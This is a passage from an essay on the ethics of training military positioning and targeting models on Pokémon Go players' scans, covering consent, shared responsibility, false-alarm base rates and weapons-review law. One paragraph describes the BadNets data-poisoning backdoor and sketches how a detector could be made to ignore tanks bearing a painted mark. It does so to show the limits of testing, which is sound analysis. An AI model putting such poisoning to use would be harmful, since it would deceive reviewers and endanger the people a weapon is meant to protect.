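Niantic Spatial correctly replies that scanning was voluntary, which rebuts the claim that the game secretly filmed people as they played. But agreeing to record a statue does not mean agreeing to every use of the recording. Someone who lets a school film him for a road-safety lesson could still object if the school sold the film to a brewery for an advertisement.

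The company also points out that players accepted its terms, which were broad enough to cover almost any product. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, a technology policy think tank, told Taylor that most people "don't read vast legal documents" before they play a video game. The terms also didn't mention soldiers. No company can list every future customer, and one that had to write to its users before each sale would struggle to keep a dataset for ten years. But Niantic could have asked players a single question about defence customers, whom its head of engineering discussed in public.

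Sulston wants regulators to ask whether a use of data is "fair and reasonable" or in the user's best interests. A 2023 government review of Australia's Privacy Act proposed a fair-and-reasonable test that would apply even when people had consented and would consider what they could reasonably expect. Those expectations would probably count against the Vantor partnership. But a company might avoid this test, as it might avoid the GDPR, by selling an anonymous model instead of the scans.

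Niantic Spatial's statement that "no single source defines the model" may well be accurate, but in the same article by Gioino, McClendon described the player scans as the high-quality data that helps the company use poorer data. The statement is also too broad a defense, because if a model had fifty sources and none defined it, the same reasoning would imply that nobody's data helped the army, even though the army has a working model.

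A better defence is that navigation is a general technology. Armies use the same GPS as hikers, military ambulance crews need to know where they are, and Niantic Spatial's technology also guides delivery robots. According to 404 Media, McClendon suggested in 2024 that this defence depends on whether a military buyer would do anything that an ordinary consumer wouldn't. He thought an identical use was "completely fine" but saw a problem if the use was specifically military.

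A system for sharing coordinates can help a soldier find her way back to a vehicle, which passes McClendon's test, or let her send a drone the coordinates of a building to attack, which does not. In October Sightline Intelligence (2026), which makes image-analysis software for drones, announced successful flight tests with Vantor's own positioning software and advertised coordinates precise enough for "target handoff", or passing a target from one system to another. Pokémon Go players contributed nothing to that software, but the partnership would connect it to Niantic Spatial's ground system. In Federal News Network's *Behind effective drone warfare, a living globe of geospatial data* (2026), the Vantor executive Will Cocos describes a much faster targeting cycle in Ukraine and in American units. Niantic Spatial has promised to work with customers so that they use its products "with respect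 for human rights and ethical principles", but the promise does not list any uses that the company would refuse.

Van den Hoven, the Delft ethicist, told Trouw that the players had "clearly been fooled", but also that it would be a good development if visual positioning helped Ukraine win a just war against an aggressor. He worried about the system falling into the wrong hands. These views are consistent, because the players' lack of consent is a separate issue from whether a military use is just or lawful.

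### Many hands

Van den Hoven also said that players had contributed to military applications "indirectly, perhaps minimally but still effectively". If the archive holds about 150 million scans, a player who uploaded 100 of them supplied 1 in every 1.5 million. That player may still bear some responsibility, even though the contribution can seem too small to count.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in 1980 as the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and noted that companies claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs did.

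Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a hypothetical case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the current through each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, though no single torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that each of them still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do harm.

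If Parfit is right, contributing only a small share does not excuse a player. But the torturers in his example know what their buttons do, while the players had no idea that an army might use their scans, and that ignorance excuses the players. A player who heard about the military buyers and kept uploading would have a weaker excuse, at least if the military use was wrong. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz ties responsibility to the intention to take part in a shared project. The players meant to help build a map for games, whereas Niantic Spatial and Vantor intend to build a positioning system for military customers.

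The players' responsibility doesn't pass to Niantic Spatial, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that someone must bear. If a man tricks someone into helping him push a stranger's car off a cliff, he is fully to blame, and would be no less so if he had pushed it alone. Niantic Spatial is likewise responsible for its own decisions to train the model and offer it to a defence contractor, and would be just as responsible if it had bought every picture from a photo agency. Using more sources reduces each supplier's share, but the company still makes the whole decision to combine them.

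Niantic Spatial can argue that it, too, is only one of many contributors, along with Vantor, the drone's manufacturer and the officer who orders a strike. The officer bears more responsibility because he chooses the target, but the company knows what kind of customer it is dealing with and can refuse, which the players could not do. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, distinguishes blame after the event from duties taken on beforehand. Duties are more useful than blame when so many parties are involved, because after an accident each can point to something that only another party knew.

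### When a detector mistakes civilians for soldiers

A target detector can do more direct harm than a navigation model. Suppose a partner trains a detector on Ukraine's combat footage. It finds 90% of the soldiers in view but also mistakes 1% of civilians for soldiers. The partner then uses it in another war, in a town where soldiers are rare.

| Invented example | Soldiers in view | Civilians in view | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
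|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line in Donbas | 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| Town in another war, same error rates | 50 | 5,000 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Same town, but the model finds 60% of soldiers and mistakes 5% of civilians | 50 | 5,000 | 30 | 250 | 11% |

In the second row, the model is exactly as good as it was in Donbas, but more than half of its alarms are now false because there are so many more civilians. The third row adds the kind of drop in performance that often occurs when a model is used on unfamiliar scenes.

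Ukraine knows where its drones recorded the frames and which kinds of people appear in them. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and the army knows where it will fly and who lives there. Withholding the raw data makes it harder to combine this knowledge. If the detector starts to mistake farmers with irrigation pipes for soldiers with rocket launchers, a British company that left the data room with only the weights has to ask Ukraine whether the training frames included any farmers.

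Ukraine owes its partners a description of what the footage covers and what it lacks, and a response when a model trained on it fails. It can't reasonably guarantee that somebody else's detector will work in the Sahel. Its responsibility grows if it learns of abuse. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another state commit an unlawful act can be responsible for that help. Ukraine would risk that responsibility if it renewed access for a partner it knew was using the resulting detector to attack civilians.

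The developer should test the detector on the terrain and people in the place where the customer plans to use it, report the false-alarm rate, and warn its other customers when something goes wrong. It should also refuse to sell to a customer that won't name this place.

The army has the heaviest duties. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. An alarm that is wrong more often than it is right leaves them unsure, even if the supplier has an impressive test score from Donbas.

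Nobody may be guilty of a crime after a mistaken strike, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for what an autonomous weapon does. His argument is less convincing if nobody had tested the detector in the kind of town where it was used, because the commander chose to take that risk. But blaming the commander on those grounds depends on somebody having had a duty to test the detector.

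### Reviewing a weapon without its training data

Article 36 of the same treaty partly creates such a duty. A state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Denmark and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but the Defense Department has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. A buyer must carry out its own review rather than rely solely on the seller's.

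The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. The last question is the difficult one for a target detector. A positioning model on a soldier's phone might never get a review, since it arguably isn't a weapon. If a manufacturer built the same model into an attack drone, reviewers would have to consider how it affected the drone's accuracy.

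Reviewers can learn a lot about a model without seeing its training data. For example, they could test a detector on 3,000 independent pictures of civilians from the intended region. If its real false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the chance of it raising no false alarms would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it raises none, reviewers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, provided the pictures are typical of what the drone will encounter. They need only the pictures and a working copy of the model. For a positioning system, they could start by testing the weaknesses that Niantic Spatial lists: dense tree cover, deserts, open sea, and building interiors without reference images.

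Without the training data, the reviewers have a harder time knowing what else to test. They may not realise, for example, that the footage contains no women in headscarves, or that their test pictures were also in the training set. They may also miss a deliberate flaw. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg altered some training pictures so that a road-sign detector worked normally but often mistook a stop sign with a sticky note on it for a speed-limit sign. Someone with access to a data room could try to make a detector ignore any tank with a certain painted mark, and ordinary tests would miss the flaw because their pictures would not include the mark.

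Having the raw data wouldn't settle these questions either. Nobody can predict a detector's behaviour by looking through 5 million frames, and a skilfully altered image may look ordinary. Tests in realistic conditions therefore remain the main evidence, and an honest description of the footage would help reviewers plan them. Ukraine could also let a partner's reviewers search the frames inside the data room, where it lets developers train models.

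Frequent model updates are a practical problem for weapons reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews also covers weapons that a state modifies after their first review. A partner that retrains its detector every month can hardly repeat the full review each time, but it could rerun a fixed set of tests and start a new review if the results got worse.

Article 36 does not protect the players, because it requires a review of whether an army can lawfully use the weapon, not of how a company obtained the data. Reviewers could approve a drone with Niantic Spatial's software without asking what a player in Utrecht had agreed to.

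### What each remedy would have changed

| Remedy | What would have changed in the Niantic Spatial case | What would have stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh consent when the purpose changes | Players could have kept their scans out of later models | Models that the company had already trained |
| Disclosure of training sources to buyers | Vantor would have known whether the model it was considering had learned from the scans | Very probably the partnership itself |
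| Records that travel with the model | An auditor could have answered Trouw's question about that particular model | The players' lack of a say |
| Duties on the final user | An army would have had to test the system where it planned to use it | Everything that the players objected to |

Asking players for fresh consent would have answered their complaint best, but only if the request came early enough. By December 2025, when Niantic Spatial announced the partnership, earlier models had already been trained on the scans and many players had stopped opening the game. If 60% of the scans came from people who were still playing, and the suppliers of half of those scans agreed, the company could have used 30% of the archive in its next model. Together with its other sources, that might have been enough for the same military capability. Asking a separate question in 2020 about products for armed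 forces would have been easier, because Niantic could have stored the scans of players who agreed separately from the start.

The Swarm's online petition *Don't Let Pokémon Go Data Guide Military Drone Attacks* calls on Scopely and Niantic Spatial to promise that neither the data nor "models trained on that data" will ever be used in military or surveillance technology. This wording covers the weights, which the companies' assurances about the scans leave out. But Scopely can promise little about the models, because it bought the games and not the mapping business. To keep such a promise, Niantic Spatial would have to give up its defence customers or train new models for them without the scans or anything derived from them.

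Telling buyers what the model was trained on would have been easy but would probably have changed little. Vantor had no obvious reason to reject a model for being trained on pictures of statues, and it could have withheld that information from Trouw. Public disclosure would have done more, since players could have protested before the deal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but it is unclear whether a positioning model would count as general-purpose.

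Records that travel with the model would have been more useful. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early version, a short document that states a model's intended uses and how well it performs in different conditions. To trace a dataset's influence, the card would also have to list the training data and every earlier model that supplied weights or answers. Each company that adapted the model would have to add its own entry. Niantic Spatial would then have had to describe Vega's training data in more detail than "real-world data". A company could still lie, so the entries would need audits or the kind of signed training log described earlier.

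Duties on the final user would do the most to protect a stranger whom a drone's camera picks out, although they would have helped De Hingh the least. Besides testing the system, an army could record which version of a model it used in each strike. If a detector mistook a farmer for a soldier, investigators could trace that version to its training sources, ask Ukraine whether the footage had included any farmers, and warn every other army that used a model trained on the same footage.
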